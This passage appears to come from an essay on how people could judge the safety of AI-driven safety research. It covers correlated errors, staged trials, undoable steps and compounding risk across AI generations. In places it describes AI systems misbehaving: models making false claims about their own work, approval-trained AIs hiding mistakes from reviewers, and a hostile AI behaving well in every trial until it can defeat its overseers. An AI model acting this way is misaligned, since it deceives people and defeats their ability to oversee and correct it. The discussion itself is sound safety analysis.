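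Two parts of this estimate are especially hard to check. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to judge what artificial tests imply about its behaviour in real use. They also have to combine many results that may share the same mistake. Suppose three studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared false assumption makes all three miss it, they all miss it at least one time in twenty. An estimate that assumes independence is then too low by a factor of about fifty, even though each study's 10 per cent figure may be correct.

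People might therefore check every one of a hundred modest contributions to safety and still misjudge what they add up to. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be more common in research by AIs, because the AIs may be copies of one model or have learned from the same data. They also expect training on human approval to leave mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

In other sciences, later work often corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to give up the idea. They could be wrong about the ether for decades without anyone being hurt, but a mistaken safety estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovered the mistake.

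This argument shows how undetected errors could arise, but not how common they would be. Bowkis and colleagues support it with history and with examples of current models making false claims about their own work, which people caught. Their conclusion matters most for the final judgement that a system is safe. Even if they are right, AI could still do a great deal of useful research that people can test piece by piece.

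### Trials, stages and steps that people can undo

An overseer who can't foresee where a whole plan leads may still be able to try part of it. For example, a company could grow the microbe that makes bacon in a sealed tank, then sell the bacon in one town, and only later sell it across the country. At each stage, people need to know that the next step is small enough to survive and that they can stop afterwards.

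Suppose that the plan has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and that the harm to the whole country would be 1,000. Going ahead everywhere at once has an expected harm of 100. Now suppose that the company first supplies one of fifty equal towns, and that a harmful effect shows up there in time with probability d. The town suffers a harm of 20 if people stop, and the country suffers the full 1,000 if they don't notice. The expected harm is

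0.1 × (20 × d + 1,000 × (1 − d)).

If d is 0.9, the expected harm is 11.8, so the trial removes most of the danger without anyone understanding how the microbe works. If d is zero, the expected harm is still 100 and the trial only causes a delay.

Several things can make d small. Some harms take a long time to appear, as with CFCs, and others appear only at full scale. People may also notice the harm too late to stop it. They can repeal a tax, but they may not be able to recover a microbe that has spread through the soil. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. They had time to act because the damage was gradual and nobody was trying to hide it.

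A hostile planner could keep d close to zero by behaving well in every trial and waiting for a stage that people can't undo. Yudkowsky expects some dangerous behaviour to appear only when an AI really could defeat the people in charge, and no safe trial can reproduce that situation. Christiano thinks that people can study this kind of deception in advance with weaker systems. If they fail to solve it, further trials of the plan will give them false confidence.

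Small steps can also accumulate risk. If each generation of AI has a 98 per cent chance of correctly establishing that the next one is safe, the chance that twenty such steps all succeed is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

People can improve on this if they notice a failed step before taking the next one. In Carlsmith's version, AIs could continue the research while people evaluated it and intervened only when they found a problem. But the AIs may build on flawed work before people find the problem.

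Stages also take time, and twenty stages of six months each would take ten years. If Yudkowsky is right that other developers will catch up within two years, they may overtake a cautious overseer long before the last stage. Carlsmith accepts that his approach depends on developers holding back the growth of AI's abilities for long enough. Governments could try to secure that time through laws and treaties, which people can judge about as well as they judge other policies. Christiano thinks such an agreement would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that it is much more likely than Yudkowsky's estimates of humanity's chances imply.
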